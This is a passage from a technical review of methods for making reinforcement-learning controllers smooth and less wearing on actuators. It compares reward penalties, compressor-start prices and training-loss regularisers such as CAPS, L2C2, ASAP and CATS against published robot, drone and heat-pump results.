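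Neither form distinguishes the ramp from the jitter, even though the jitter reverses direction at every step and the ramp never does. A penalty on the second difference, a_t − 2a_(t−1) + a_(t−2), does distinguish them, because the second difference is zero along the ramp and has a magnitude of 0.2 at each step of the jitter.

The two forms also respond differently to errors. Let σ again be the future reward that one more unit of command would bring, and ignore the effect of today's command on tomorrow's charge. With the squared form, the best command is

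a_t = a_(t−1) + σ / (2w)

so any nonzero σ moves the command. If sensor noise or an error in the critic makes σ alternate between +0.2w and −0.2w, the command changes by 0.1 each time, which is exactly the jitter in the table. With the absolute form, the best choice is to hold the command still whenever σ lies between −w and +w. A neural network can only approximate such a hold, because its output varies smoothly with its input.

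The right weight also depends on the control rate. If a command rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one second, the squared changes between commands add up to 0.1 at 10 commands a second but only 0.01 at 100. The absolute changes add up to 1 in both cases. A squared penalty that worked on one robot can therefore be ten times too weak for the same motion on a robot with ten times the control rate.

### Why the policy needs to know its last command

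An ordinary policy computes its command from the current observation alone. The action-rate penalty also depends on the previous command, so a policy that doesn't receive that command as an input can't determine which new command would incur a low penalty.

The thermostat with hysteresis turns the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. At 20 degrees, it leaves the heating on if it is already on and off if it is already off. A policy that observes only the temperature has to give the same command in both cases, so it can't reproduce this rule, however heavily the reward penalises switching.

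The same problem arises with continuous commands. Suppose the plant reaches a particular state half the time after a command of 0.2 and half the time after 0.8, and the two commands serve the task equally well in that state. If the policy's input includes the previous command, the policy can repeat it and incur no penalty. Otherwise, the best it can do under the squared form is to choose 0.5, which incurs a penalty of 0.09w every time. The critic is also harder to train, because the same observation and command produce different rewards depending on a previous command that isn't in its input.

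A penalty can still have some effect when the policy doesn't receive its previous command as an input, since a policy whose output varies less with the observation also changes its command less. But designers who penalize changes or starts commonly include the previous command, as in the successor to the Neuroflight drone controller. The policy's output can then change even while the plant's state stays constant, so the policy could in principle oscillate in response to its own commands.

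### When a control penalty backfires

Penalizing commands doesn't always make them smaller. Bohez and colleagues trained policies for three simulated tasks with the standard reward, which includes a bonus for small commands, and again without that bonus. They measured control effort as the average size of the forces the policy commanded.

| Task | Effort without the bonus | Effort with the bonus |
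|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid standing | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 26.8 | 29.6 |

On the walking task, controllers trained with the bonus for small commands used about 10 per cent more effort. Bohez and colleagues suggest that the standard reward changes which gait is best by mixing the bonus with the task. They give only averages for this comparison, so chance variation between training runs may also explain the difference.

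The walking result doesn't support the stronger claim that a penalty on command changes can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. That task gave a reward at every step, and its bonus depended on the size of the commands, so a steady force and an alternating force of the same size counted equally. In the sparse-reward experiments of Seyde and colleagues, penalties suppressed exploration and the resulting policies barely moved.

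The claim could be true, because an absolute penalty makes it worthwhile to ignore small errors. The plant may then drift until it needs a larger correction, and a fast tremor could turn into a slow swing. To test this, a researcher would have to train policies on the same sparse reward with and without an action-rate penalty, and count reversals only in policies that solve the task.

### A limit on task performance instead of a fixed weight

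Choosing w is hard because a weight has no obvious physical meaning. If it is too small, the policy ignores it, and if it is too large, the policy neglects the task. Bohez and colleagues replaced the weight with a minimum level of task performance, which is easier to state. Their method looks for the policy with the lowest cost among those that do the task well enough:

minimise the expected total cost, subject to expected total reward ≥ R_min

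During training, the policy maximises

λ · (Q_r − V_min) − Q_c

where Q_r and Q_c are the critic's estimates of future reward and future cost, and V_min is the required level of future reward. The multiplier λ rises while the policy falls short of the requirement and falls once the policy exceeds it. The method starts λ at its highest value, so early training concentrates almost entirely on the task. This avoids charging for movement before the policy has learned that movement is useful.

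On the humanoid standing task, the method reduced control effort to 5.6, about 80 per cent less than with the standard reward, and the policy stood equally well. Part of the reduction came from placing the robot's legs closer together. On the walking task, effort fell to 21.6, but the robot walked more slowly because nothing in the problem rewarded it for exceeding the minimum.

The researchers then trained a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk at a minimum speed with as little motor power as possible. For comparison, they also trained it with fixed weights and no extra reward for speed above the target. These are the results for a target of 0.5 metres per second, averaged over four training runs.

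| Weight on power | Speed above or below target (m/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | −0.50 | 61 |
| 0.001 | +0.13 | 251 |
| 0.0003 | +0.13 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | +0.26 | 808 |
| Adjusted during training | +0.05 | 143 |

The robot stood still with the largest weight. With the adjusted multiplier, it came closest to the target and used 43 per cent less power than the best robot that walked with a fixed weight in its reward. At a target of 0.1 metres per second, however, a fixed weight of 0.001 gave nearly the right speed with 104 watts, compared with 127 for the adjusted multiplier. The designer would still have had to find that weight by trial and error, and it was a poor choice for the faster target.

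The method guarantees a level of task performance, but a plant with a compressor limit of 12 starts an hour needs the best performance that stays within a fixed amount of wear. Bohez and colleagues note that the theory works equally well for this reversed problem. However, a constraint on an expected total allows a policy to alternate between an hour with 24 starts and an hour with none. They therefore also developed a version with a separate multiplier for each state, which held the Minitaur's speed steadier during training. Even this version constrains only an estimate of future behavior, so it doesn't physically prevent a thirteenth start in an hour.

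A constraint also can't make up for a poorly chosen cost. Motor power rises with a steady load as well as with jitter, and Bohez and colleagues report the robot's power use but not how often its motors reversed.

### Torque peaks in soccer robots

Some designers penalize the load that breaks a particular part. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall to play one-on-one soccer. The policies learned fast gaits and hard kicks in simulation, but on the real robots, the impact of the feet against the ground or the ball overloaded the knees and broke their gears.

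The researchers added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton metres at the knee, summed over time. The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton metres, so they couldn't reach the threshold on their own. The penalty was aimed at external shocks, which an action-rate penalty could easily have missed, since a leg can hit the ground while following a smooth command.

With this penalty and a reward for keeping the body upright, the robots rarely broke knee gears and still played well. They walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the manufacturer's scripted gait after tuning. The paper gives no breakage counts from before or after the change, and the researchers didn't test the torque penalty separately. They also limited the range of each joint and filtered the commands, so the penalty may be only part of the reason the gears rarely broke.

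The penalty applied only to the knees. The robots' performance still declined quickly, mainly because the hip joints worked loose or the position sensors lost their calibration, and the team had to service the robots regularly. The team had also modified the hips mechanically to reduce fatigue breakages. Penalizing knee torque does not train the policy to reduce strain on the hips, and a gait that reduces strain on one joint may increase it on another.

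### Remaining tool life

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, went further by rewarding the controller for a tool's estimated remaining life. Their robot arm uses the tool to push a 2-kilogram cylinder to a target. The tool is not an actuator, but they estimate its life with the standard fatigue calculation, which could also apply to a gear.

After each simulated attempt, a computer model divides the tool into small elements and works out how the stress in each one varied. An algorithm called rainflow counting sorts the stresses into cycles by size, and Miner's rule adds up the fractions of life that they use:

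D = Σ n_k / N_k

where n_k is the number of cycles of size k and N_k the number that the material survives. If an attempt uses up a thousandth of an element's life, D is 0.001, and the element can survive 1/D − 1 = 999 more attempts. The tool's remaining life is that of its weakest element.

The estimate is available only at the end of an attempt, so the researchers turned it into a reward by crediting part of it to each earlier step, with less for steps further from the end. They gave this reward only for successful attempts, because otherwise the policy could preserve the tool by not using it.

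The other problem was scaling the reward, because nobody knows in advance how long a tool could last. One version of the reward was 1 − 1/L, where L is the remaining life. This gives 0.999 for a tool with 1,000 attempts left and 0.999875 for one with 8,000, so an eightfold improvement barely changes the reward. The final method compared each tool's remaining life with the values from up to 500 recent successful attempts. The reward was about 0 for a life near the bottom of their range and about 1 for a life near the top.

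In simulation, four differently shaped tools lasted between 1.33 and 8.01 times as long with this reward as with a reward for the task alone, with only a small loss of accuracy. The 1 − 1/L version gave shorter lives than this reward on all four. A policy trained to minimise the torque at the end of the arm also did worse than the full method, most clearly on two of the tools. It often pushed with a part of the tool that needed little torque but was structurally weak, so low torque didn't guarantee low stress where the tool would break.

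Wu and colleagues also ran their policies on a physical arm until the tools failed, and they report that the tools lasted longer there too. Few studies of learned control test wear to the point of failure. The tools were 3D-printed plastic, notched to break sooner. This makes it practical to compare policies but gives little information about lifetimes in ordinary use.

The method needs a model of the part, its material and the forces on it. The reward also doesn't reflect what the extra life is worth, since it ranges from about 0 to 1 regardless of the tool's price.

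### Fatigue in the Industrial Benchmark

A reward term can carry the name of a damage mechanism without charging for movement. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, describe the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation that researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich designed to be as difficult as controlling a gas or wind turbine. It isn't a model of any real machine. The policy adjusts three settings, named velocity, gain and shift, and receives the reward

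r = −consumption − 3 · fatigue

Fatigue starts from a basic value that depends on velocity v and gain g, each between 0 and 100:

max( 0, 30,000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01 · g² )

The simulation then amplifies this value by an amount that depends on chance and two hidden variables. High settings reduce fatigue but increase consumption, so the policy has to balance the two.

Neither the basic fatigue value nor the amplification includes a penalty for changing the settings. With v at 50 and g held at 50, basic fatigue is 60.7. If the policy switches g between 45 and 55 at every step, which the benchmark permits, the average falls slightly to 60.5. Consumption rises a little, but the benchmark doesn't model the wear that each reversal would cause in a gear.

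Like real damage, the hidden variables can build up unnoticed, and past a threshold they grow by 10 per cent a step and sharply increase fatigue. But they reset once the policy returns to favourable settings, whereas a worn bearing doesn't recover. The benchmark is also designed to reward the policy for moving the shift setting back and forth in a fixed rhythm. A good score on the Industrial Benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a policy is gentle with actuators.

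Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the benchmark for a different task, making the output reach a target of 70. They argue that the original reward encourages inaction because it contains only penalties, and that a reward based only on the error encourages bang-bang control. The first criticism depends on their choice of task, because in the original design the setpoint represents an outside condition, such as the load on a power plant, and the policy isn't supposed to make the output match it.

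Their own reward combined the two:

r = −( (error / 10)² + 0.005 · consumption + 0.005 · fatigue )

An error of 10 units lowers the reward by one point, as does a fatigue value of 200. With this reward, the algorithm DDPG still learned bang-bang control and never settled at the target in the run the paper illustrates. Gu and colleagues attribute this to its critic's tendency to overestimate the value of extreme commands. TD3, which uses two critics to counter that tendency, reached the target smoothly in its best runs but failed completely in others. A larger fatigue weight wouldn't necessarily have helped DDPG, because the fatigue term doesn't penalize switching.

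The most reliable solution used a conventional controller without a derivative term, instead of the learned policy, to set velocity. The researchers fixed gain and shift at the values TD3 had found. This setup scored −203, about the same as the best TD3 run, while the same type of controller with neutral settings scored −292.

### An hourly allowance for compressor starts

Designers can base a penalty for wear on manufacturers' limits on compressor starts. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits in a simulated factory system that supplies compressed air. Some of the compressors vary their speed, while others can only be on or off. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity and penalties for excess pressure and excess switching.

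Each on-off compressor has an hourly switching allowance, which is based on the manufacturer's limit and refills a little at every time step. The policy incurs a penalty only when it exceeds the allowance. The researchers chose the size of the penalty in preliminary trials. They report that the policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing controller and consistently stayed within the system's limits.

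This design doesn't penalize switching until it reaches the limit. If each start saved even a little energy, a policy allowed 12 starts an hour would earn more reward by using all 12, or 105,120 a year. A manufacturer's limit is a maximum and doesn't imply that the equipment should start that often for years.

An allowance that refills gradually can also permit bursts of starts. If the counter can store a full hour's allowance, a compressor that has been idle can start 12 times in quick succession and nearly 12 more times as the counter refills. That is almost 24 starts within an hour, nearly twice Danfoss's limit. Lowering the maximum the counter can store would prevent this.

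### A price for every start

In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) instead penalized their controller each time it started a heat pump. The heat pump is in a simulated house from BOPTEST, a public set of building simulations for comparing controllers. Every 15 minutes, the controller chooses a capacity between 0 (off) and 1 (full power).

The price comes from a simple calculation. A replacement compressor costs about 2,000 euros and has a rating of about 150,000 starts, so each start uses up

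2,000 / 150,000 = 0.0133 euros

of its value. The reward subtracts this amount for each start, the cost of electricity in euros, and one point for each kelvin-hour of discomfort, meaning one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. Starts less than an hour apart incur a surcharge. The policy also observes whether the compressor was on in the previous step and for how long it has been in that state.

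An engineer can check this price, unlike an arbitrary weight. The price is also very small. One kelvin-hour of discomfort costs as much as 75 starts. For a heat pump that draws 2 kilowatts at 0.25 euros per kilowatt-hour, a start costs as much as 96 seconds of running.

Ahmed and colleagues trained one policy with SAC and another with PPO on a fast approximate model of the house. They then tested both in BOPTEST for 14 days of peak heating demand and 14 days of typical demand, and compared them with the simulator's built-in controller.

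| Period and controller | Starts per day | Average command change per step | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Reported energy cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak: built-in | 1.07 | 0.021 | 8.38 | 0.909 |
| Peak: SAC | 0 | 0.046 | 0.78 | 1.013 |
| Peak: PPO | 4.29 | 0.096 | 6.88 | 0.631 |
| Typical: built-in | 1.50 | 0.018 | 9.45 | 0.413 |
| Typical: SAC | 0 | 0.025 | 6.32 | 0.631 |
| Typical: PPO | 2.64 | 0.055 | 9.09 | 0.255 |

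The SAC policy kept the compressor on throughout and varied its capacity. The PPO policy switched it between off and full power, and in the peak period started it about four times as often as the built-in controller did. The SAC policy's energy cost was higher than the built-in controller's by 11.5 per cent in the peak period and 53 per cent in the typical period. The paper's summary gives the peak-period figure.

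Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to SAC's reward for randomness, which draws commands away from the limits, as did one of the bonuses that He and colleagues tested. But the heat-pump paper gives one result per algorithm and period, with no spread across training runs, so it can't show how consistently either algorithm behaves this way. It also reports no policy trained without the penalty for starts. The penalty may have had no effect on SAC, which might have kept the compressor running anyway.

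Under the study's assumptions, the PPO policy's starts aren't alarming. At 4.29 starts a day, every day of the year, the compressor would take about 96 years to reach its rated 150,000 starts. A 15-minute interval allows at most 48 starts a day, one in every second interval, and at that rate the compressor would reach its rating in about 8.6 years. A low price therefore fairly reflects the assumed wear. If the rating overstates how many starts a particular compressor can survive, the price is too low in the same proportion.

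The penalty also covers only starts. In the peak period, the SAC policy's command changed more than twice as much per step as the built-in controller's. Speed changes probably harm a compressor less than starts do, but the reward does not penalize them at all.

### The 0.1 per cent loophole

The SAC policy's count of zero starts depends on how the reward defines "on". The compressor counts as on whenever the command is above 0.1 per cent of capacity, so a policy can avoid the start penalty by lowering the command almost to zero instead of switching off.

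The SAC policy's commands did fall that low, to 0.7 per cent in the peak period and about 0.1 per cent in the typical one. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is permissive and put the lowest stable capacity of a real variable-speed heat pump at 10 to 20 per cent. Below that, a real machine would have to stop or deliver more heat than the policy commanded.

In the typical period, the policy's average command was 9.8 per cent, which is below that range. A heat pump with a minimum of 20 per cent would have to be off at least half the time to deliver the same average. One with a minimum of 10 per cent could run almost continuously, but only if it stayed close to that minimum and lost most of its modulation. The simulation result of zero starts therefore doesn't carry over to a real compressor, and we don't know how many starts the policy would make there.

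The comparison with the built-in controller also uses two definitions of "on". Under the built-in controller, the researchers counted the heat pump as on when it drew more than 50 watts. If full capacity takes 3 kilowatts, a command of 0.7 per cent corresponds to roughly 21 watts, which would count as on for the SAC policy but off for the built-in controller. The threshold for penalising starts should be the lowest level at which the machine actually runs, and it should be the same for every controller in the comparison.

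### Whether the avoided wear repays the energy

Ahmed and colleagues also claim that the SAC policy saves more by avoiding starts than it adds in energy costs. In the peak period, it avoided 15 starts, saving 0.20 euros, and used 0.10 euros more energy. In the typical period, it avoided 21 starts, saving 0.28 euros, and used 0.22 euros more energy.

The energy figures make this doubtful. The paper gives the built-in controller's energy use as 3.478 kilowatt-hours for the 14 days of peak demand, an average of about 10 watts, which is far too little to heat a house in winter. The numbers would be plausible if the simulator reported energy and cost per square metre of floor, but the paper labels them only as kilowatt-hours and euros.

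If the energy figures are per square metre, the extra energy for a 100-square-metre house costs about 10 euros in the peak period and 22 in the typical one. The avoided starts are still worth only 0.20 and 0.28 euros, because the whole house has one compressor. The extra energy would therefore cost 50 to 80 times as much as the wear it prevents. The policy might still be worthwhile because it also makes the home more comfortable, but the reduction in compressor wear would not justify it.

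The unit also affects whether PPO did worse than SAC. As reported, the peak-period figures for discomfort, energy and starts, excluding the surcharge, add up to 1.8 for SAC and 8.3 for PPO, which would mean that PPO failed to find the better policy. For 100 square metres at the same cost per square metre, the totals are about 102 for SAC and 71 for PPO. If the training reward charged for the energy of the whole house, PPO's policy of frequent starts and colder rooms scored better under that reward, and the charge of 0.0133 euros per start was too small to change that.

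## Training the policy to be smooth

Designers can also leave the reward alone and add a smoothness term to the training loss, the number that the algorithm reduces when it adjusts the policy's weights θ:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_smooth(θ)

For SAC and TD3, L_task is mainly the negative of the critic's score for the policy's commands. The factor λ sets the weight on smoothness.

### A term in the loss instead of the reward

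When an action-rate penalty is part of the reward, the critic first has to learn how each command affects future penalties, and the policy then follows the critic's gradient, including any errors in it. A loss term needs no critic, because the policy's output is a known function of its weights and the algorithm can compute the gradient of L_smooth directly. Mysore and colleagues preferred this approach partly because earlier research had found that learned value estimates can steer training in a different direction from the true values.

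The policy doesn't need its last command as an input. A typical smoothness term takes two consecutive recorded states and compares the commands the current policy would give in each. The term is used only during training, and in most of these methods the finished policy is an ordinary network that runs as fast as one trained without it.

In the gain example, consecutive commands differ by 0.01 · K² · x, where K is the gain and x is the plant's deviation from its target. At a deviation of 0.01, the difference is 1.0 for a gain of 100 and only 0.009 for a gain of 9.5, so a penalty on the difference pushes the gain down. But the penalty can only act on movement or noise that occurs in training. If the plant rests exactly on target and the sensor is perfect, consecutive states are identical and the penalty is zero for any gain.

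The task's reward stays the same, but the policy no longer maximises reward alone, and a large λ can outweigh the task. Choosing λ is no easier than choosing a weight in the reward. If a designer doubles every reward, the critic's slopes double too, but the smoothness term stays the same, so its relative influence halves.

A loss term also takes the recorded states as given, so it only makes the commands in those states more similar. A penalty in the reward can teach a robot to choose a gait that needs fewer corrections later.

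### CAPS and the 2020 drone flights

Most later methods build on CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues published in 2020. Its loss is

L = L_task + λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖ + λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

where π(s) is the policy's command in state s. The λ_T term promotes temporal smoothness by comparing consecutive states. The λ_S term promotes spatial smoothness by comparing s_t with s̄_t, a copy of s_t with random noise added. The designer sets the amount of noise to match the expected sensor error.

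Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four algorithms, training 11 policies for each combination. The commands became smoother in all 16 combinations. The mean return fell in nine and rose in seven, including with all four algorithms on the ant. With SAC, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell by only about 6 per cent on the lunar lander and the ant.

The drone experiments used the same algorithm, network and deployment software as Neuroflight but a much simpler reward, based on tracking error and a minimum thrust. Ten policies of each type were trained and flown on the real aircraft.

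| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The drop in current from 22.87 to 4.86 amps is the "almost 80% reduction in power consumption" in the paper's summary. Power fell by the same proportion if the battery voltage was the same. All ten CAPS policies could fly, whereas the Neuroflight policy was the best of many.

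The lower current came with a tracking error 79 per cent larger than Neuroflight's, which the researchers considered acceptable for flight. Part of the drop may have occurred because the drone followed the pilot's commands less closely. The policies with only the spatial term drew the least current and tracked worst. The same group's reward-based method, RE+AL, drew 5.86 amps on this drone, slightly more than CAPS, but had less than half the tracking error.

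The flights also don't separate the effect of CAPS from that of the simpler reward, because the group didn't fly a policy trained on that reward alone. They did make this comparison in simulation, where CAPS greatly reduced motor oscillation and tracking was similar. The paper claims less motor wear, but the researchers measured current, not wear.

Policies trained with only the temporal term were smooth in simulation but much less so in the air, where their smoothness score was about 20 times as high (higher means less smooth). With both terms, the score was about eight times as high in the air as in simulation. Mysore and colleagues had expected this, since a penalty along simulated paths gives no direct protection against noise and movements that the simulator leaves out.

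### Local neighbourhoods: L2C2 and its redesign

The spatial term in CAPS adds the same amount of noise in every state and in every direction. That can blur distinctions the policy needs, such as whether a foot is just above the ground or just touching it. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint), which Kobayashi published in 2022, scales the neighbourhood to the plant's own movement. It compares s_t with

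s̃ = s_t + σ · (s_(t+1) − s_t) · ε

where ε contains a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each observed quantity, and σ is normally 1. Quantities that are changing fast get a wide range and quantities that stand still get none. The loss is

w · D(π(s_t), π(s̃)), with w = λ / (max|ε| + ν)

Here D measures how much the policy's command probabilities differ between the two states. The constant ν prevents division by zero, and the weight w is larger for points close to s_t.

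The original version often had little effect. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trace this to three faults in the implementation and propose a fix for each:

- With many observed quantities, at least one random number is nearly always close to 1 or −1. For 30 quantities, the largest magnitude averages 0.97, so almost every point gets the lowest weight. The redesign raises max|ε| to a power that grows with the number of quantities.
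- The original D levels off at 1. Where the policy's behaviour differs most between two states, the gradient therefore nearly vanishes. The redesign uses a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.
- The original averages over all samples, so it keeps smoothing states that are already smooth. The redesign replaces the average with T · ln Σ exp(w_i · D_i / T), where T is the mean of w · D. A sample at three times the mean then has about seven times as much influence as an average one.

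The comparison covered three simulated tasks and two algorithms, with 20 training runs per condition and noisy sensors in the tests. The redesign gave smoother commands in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and a better return in five. The original L2C2 barely helped. The simplified L2C2 used in many humanoid projects helped moderately. It uses one random number for all quantities and a plain squared difference between commands.

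They then ran policies on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, repeating a fixed sequence of speed commands ten times. With the redesign, the robot used lower joint torques and did less mechanical work, estimated as torque times joint speed. Its body also accelerated less vertically, which suggests softer landings. It followed the commanded speeds about as well as it did without the extra term.

These measurements reflect wear more closely than a smoothness score does, because torque loads the gears and landings jolt them. But the ten repetitions only show variation between walks, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs. The training reward also kept the manufacturer's own smoothness penalties, so the test measured the effect of adding L2C2 to them.

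### Changes of the change: Grad-CAPS

In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind PAVE, build their loss term on the second difference, which is zero on a steady ramp but not on a zigzag. For one motor, the Grad-CAPS loss is

|(a_(t+1) − a_t) − (a_t − a_(t−1))| · tanh( 1 / |a_(t+1) − a_(t−1)| )

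plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The part before the tanh is the second difference. The tanh factor reduces the loss when the command makes real progress over the two steps.

The team included the factor because a policy can shrink its second differences by making all its changes smaller, which would bring back the over-smoothing they wanted to avoid. They first considered dividing the second difference by the net movement. A zigzag of +15 and −10 has a second difference of 25 and a net movement of 5, for a ratio of 5. Two steps of +15 and +10 have a second difference of 5 and a net movement of 25, for a ratio of 0.2. A zigzag of +3 and −2 also has a ratio of 5, so the result wouldn't depend on the scale of the commands.

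The published loss keeps only part of this advantage. The tanh limits the factor to 1 so that the loss can't become huge when the net movement is tiny. For commands between −1 and +1, the net movement is at most 2, so the factor never falls below 0.46. With commands in that range, reducing a tremor to a tenth of its size again reduces its loss to about a tenth.

Lee and colleagues tested Grad-CAPS and CAPS with four algorithms on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Grad-CAPS usually gave the best return, but neither method always made the commands smoother. The average command change was larger than with ordinary training in 4 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task for Grad-CAPS and in 6 for CAPS. With the DDPG algorithm on the cart-pole, CAPS increased it sixfold.

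### Prediction from the preceding state: ASAP

CAPS and L2C2 generate artificial nearby states for comparison, some of which may be physically impossible. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) presents ASAP, a method that uses only states that occurred. It treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same preceding state.

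The policy network gets a second output, p(s_(t−1)), which predicts the command that will come next. The loss has three additional terms:

λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − p(s_(t−1))‖² + λ_P · ‖p(s_(t−1)) − π(s_t)‖² + λ_T · L_Grad

The first two terms look identical, but the λ_S term adjusts only the command, moving it towards the prediction, and the λ_P term adjusts only the prediction, moving it towards the command. If several states can follow s_(t−1), the prediction settles near the average of their commands, and each command moves towards that average. L_Grad is a version of the Grad-CAPS penalty.

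The definition depends on randomness. In a simulator without random disturbances, the same state and command lead to the same next state. States that follow s_(t−1) then differ only because the policy tried different commands there, so ASAP does little to constrain the policy in directions where exploration never pushes the plant.

Kwak and Hwang report that ASAP reduced the smoothness score by an average of 43 per cent with PPO and 28 per cent with SAC on six tasks. When a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, its mean distance from the target also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, the smoothness score fell by 60 per cent, but the return varied about twice as much between runs. The researchers suggest that smoothing restricted exploration and that some runs never learned the task properly.

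### Limits on sensitivity itself

Another family of methods limits the policy sensitivity, ‖J‖, directly. LipsNet (2023) builds the limit into the network. As Kobayashi and Yamanaka describe it, LipsNet computes the gradient of an ordinary network's output f(s) and rescales the output to a sensitivity that it also learns:

π(s) = k(s) · f(s) / ‖J_f(s)‖

If k and the norm change slowly, the sensitivity of π is about k(s). Training penalises large k, so the policy stays sensitive only where the task rewards sensitivity. However, the controller has to compute a Jacobian for every command, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer.

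LipsNet++ (2025) moves this cost into training by adding a penalty on ‖J(s)‖ to the loss. It also passes the observations through a learned frequency filter. Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP (2025), penalise the slope of the policy's log-probability:

λ · ‖∇_s ln π(a|s)‖²

For one command drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation d, the average of this penalty is λ · ‖∇μ‖² / d². Doubling d therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the mean less sensitive to the state. A policy could lower the LCP penalty partly by exploring more widely, and that gain would disappear when the operator switches off the randomness for deployment.

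Tests of LCP by other groups have been unfavourable. In Kobayashi and Yamanaka's comparison, it increased jitter on a double pendulum with one algorithm and didn't reliably reduce it elsewhere. They attribute this to LCP focusing on an infinitely small neighbourhood, whereas real sensor errors have a definite size. However, they chose LCP's weight on the double pendulum and used the same value for every task.

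Kwak and Hwang found that, with SAC, LipsNet alone barely changed the hopper's smoothness score and made the walker's slightly worse. Adding ASAP to LipsNet cut the scores by about half and raised the returns. Ahn and colleagues tried eight settings of LipsNet++ for each task and algorithm. LipsNet++ made the ant's commands much smoother with PPO, but on the pendulum the return fell from −218 to −671 and the commands became rougher.

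### Smoothing that yields to return: DAMPER

All the methods so far add their terms with fixed weights. In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) use the simplest smoothness term, the squared difference between consecutive commands, and change how training combines it with the task. Let g_R be the gradient of the task loss and g_T the gradient of the smoothness term. If the two conflict, meaning that g_R · g_T is negative, DAMPER removes the conflicting part:

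g̃_T = g_T − ( g_R · g_T / ‖g_R‖² ) · g_R

Otherwise g̃_T is simply g_T. The update then follows

g = g_R + ( ‖g_R‖ / ‖g_T‖ ) · q^(1−η) · g̃_T

where q is the ratio ‖g_T‖ / ‖g_R‖, or 1 if the ratio is larger. The setting η runs from 0 to 1. At 0, DAMPER only caps a large smoothness gradient, and at 1 it also scales up a small one to match the task gradient before removing the conflict.

For example, let g_R be (1, 0) and g_T be (−0.3, 0.4). A plain sum gives (0.7, 0.4), so progress on the task drops by 30 per cent. DAMPER removes the −0.3, so progress on the task stays at 1. Its update is (1, 0.4) with η = 0 and (1, 0.8) with η = 1.

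Ko and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step of this kind always reduces the task loss. But the proof covers only one step with a fixed critic, and the task loss is based on the critic's estimate of how well the policy will do, so the actual return can still fall. Across six tasks with TD3 and SAC, DAMPER gave smoother commands than ordinary training in all 12 combinations, but the mean return was lower in seven. With TD3 on the hopper, the smoothness score fell from 3.06 to 0.24 (lower is smoother) and the return fell from 3,604 to 3,078.

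The conflict rule still mattered. Without it, the hopper's smoothness score fell further, to 0.05, but only because the hopper hardly hopped, and its return was just 317.

### CATS: a temporal penalty that grows during training

CATS, which Ahn and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses the same squared difference between consecutive commands and no spatial term. Ahn and colleagues prove that this temporal penalty also indirectly affects states off the path the plant takes. Researchers had generally assumed that it acts only along that path and so can't protect against sensor noise.

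Write μ(s) for the policy's command and s′ for the state that follows s. The temporal penalty L_T is the average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖². Now choose a next state s′, and independently draw two states u and v from those that can lead to it. Let L_S be the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖². The result is

L_S ≤ 2 · L_T

To see why, fix s′ and let m be the average command in the states that can lead to it. The average squared distance from any point is the variance plus the squared distance from that point to the mean:

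average of ‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = average of ‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

Two independent draws differ, on average, by twice the variance:

average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2 · average of ‖μ(u) − m‖²

The left side of the second equation is therefore at most twice the left side of the first. Averaging over all next states gives the result. Suppose two equally likely states lead to s′, with commands of 0.2 and 0.4, and the command in s′ is 0.3. Then L_T is 0.01 and L_S is 0.02, exactly twice as large. The penalty pulls both commands towards 0.3 and so towards each other.

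Protection against noise requires that nearby states share next states, which the proof doesn't show. If only one state can lead to s′, then u and v are always the same state, L_S is zero and the bound is trivial. Ahn and colleagues therefore treated the link to noise as a hypothesis and tested it by adding sensor noise to trained policies and measuring how much the commands changed. Except with SAC on the lunar lander, the CATS policies were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods with an explicit spatial term.

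CATS also raises the penalty gradually:

L = L_task + (k/K) · λ · L_T

where k is the number of training steps so far and K the planned total. Early on, the policy can search for good behaviour without much restriction, much as in the method of Bohez and colleagues. With SAC on the ant, CATS reached a return of 4,251. The full penalty from the start gave 2,572, and half the penalty throughout gave 3,129, both below ordinary training's 3,656. With PPO on the ant, however, the ramp made no difference to the return.

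The table compares ordinary training, CATS and the smoothest of the other methods that Ahn and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the smoothness score, then the return.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary | CATS | Smoothest other method |
|---|---|---|---|
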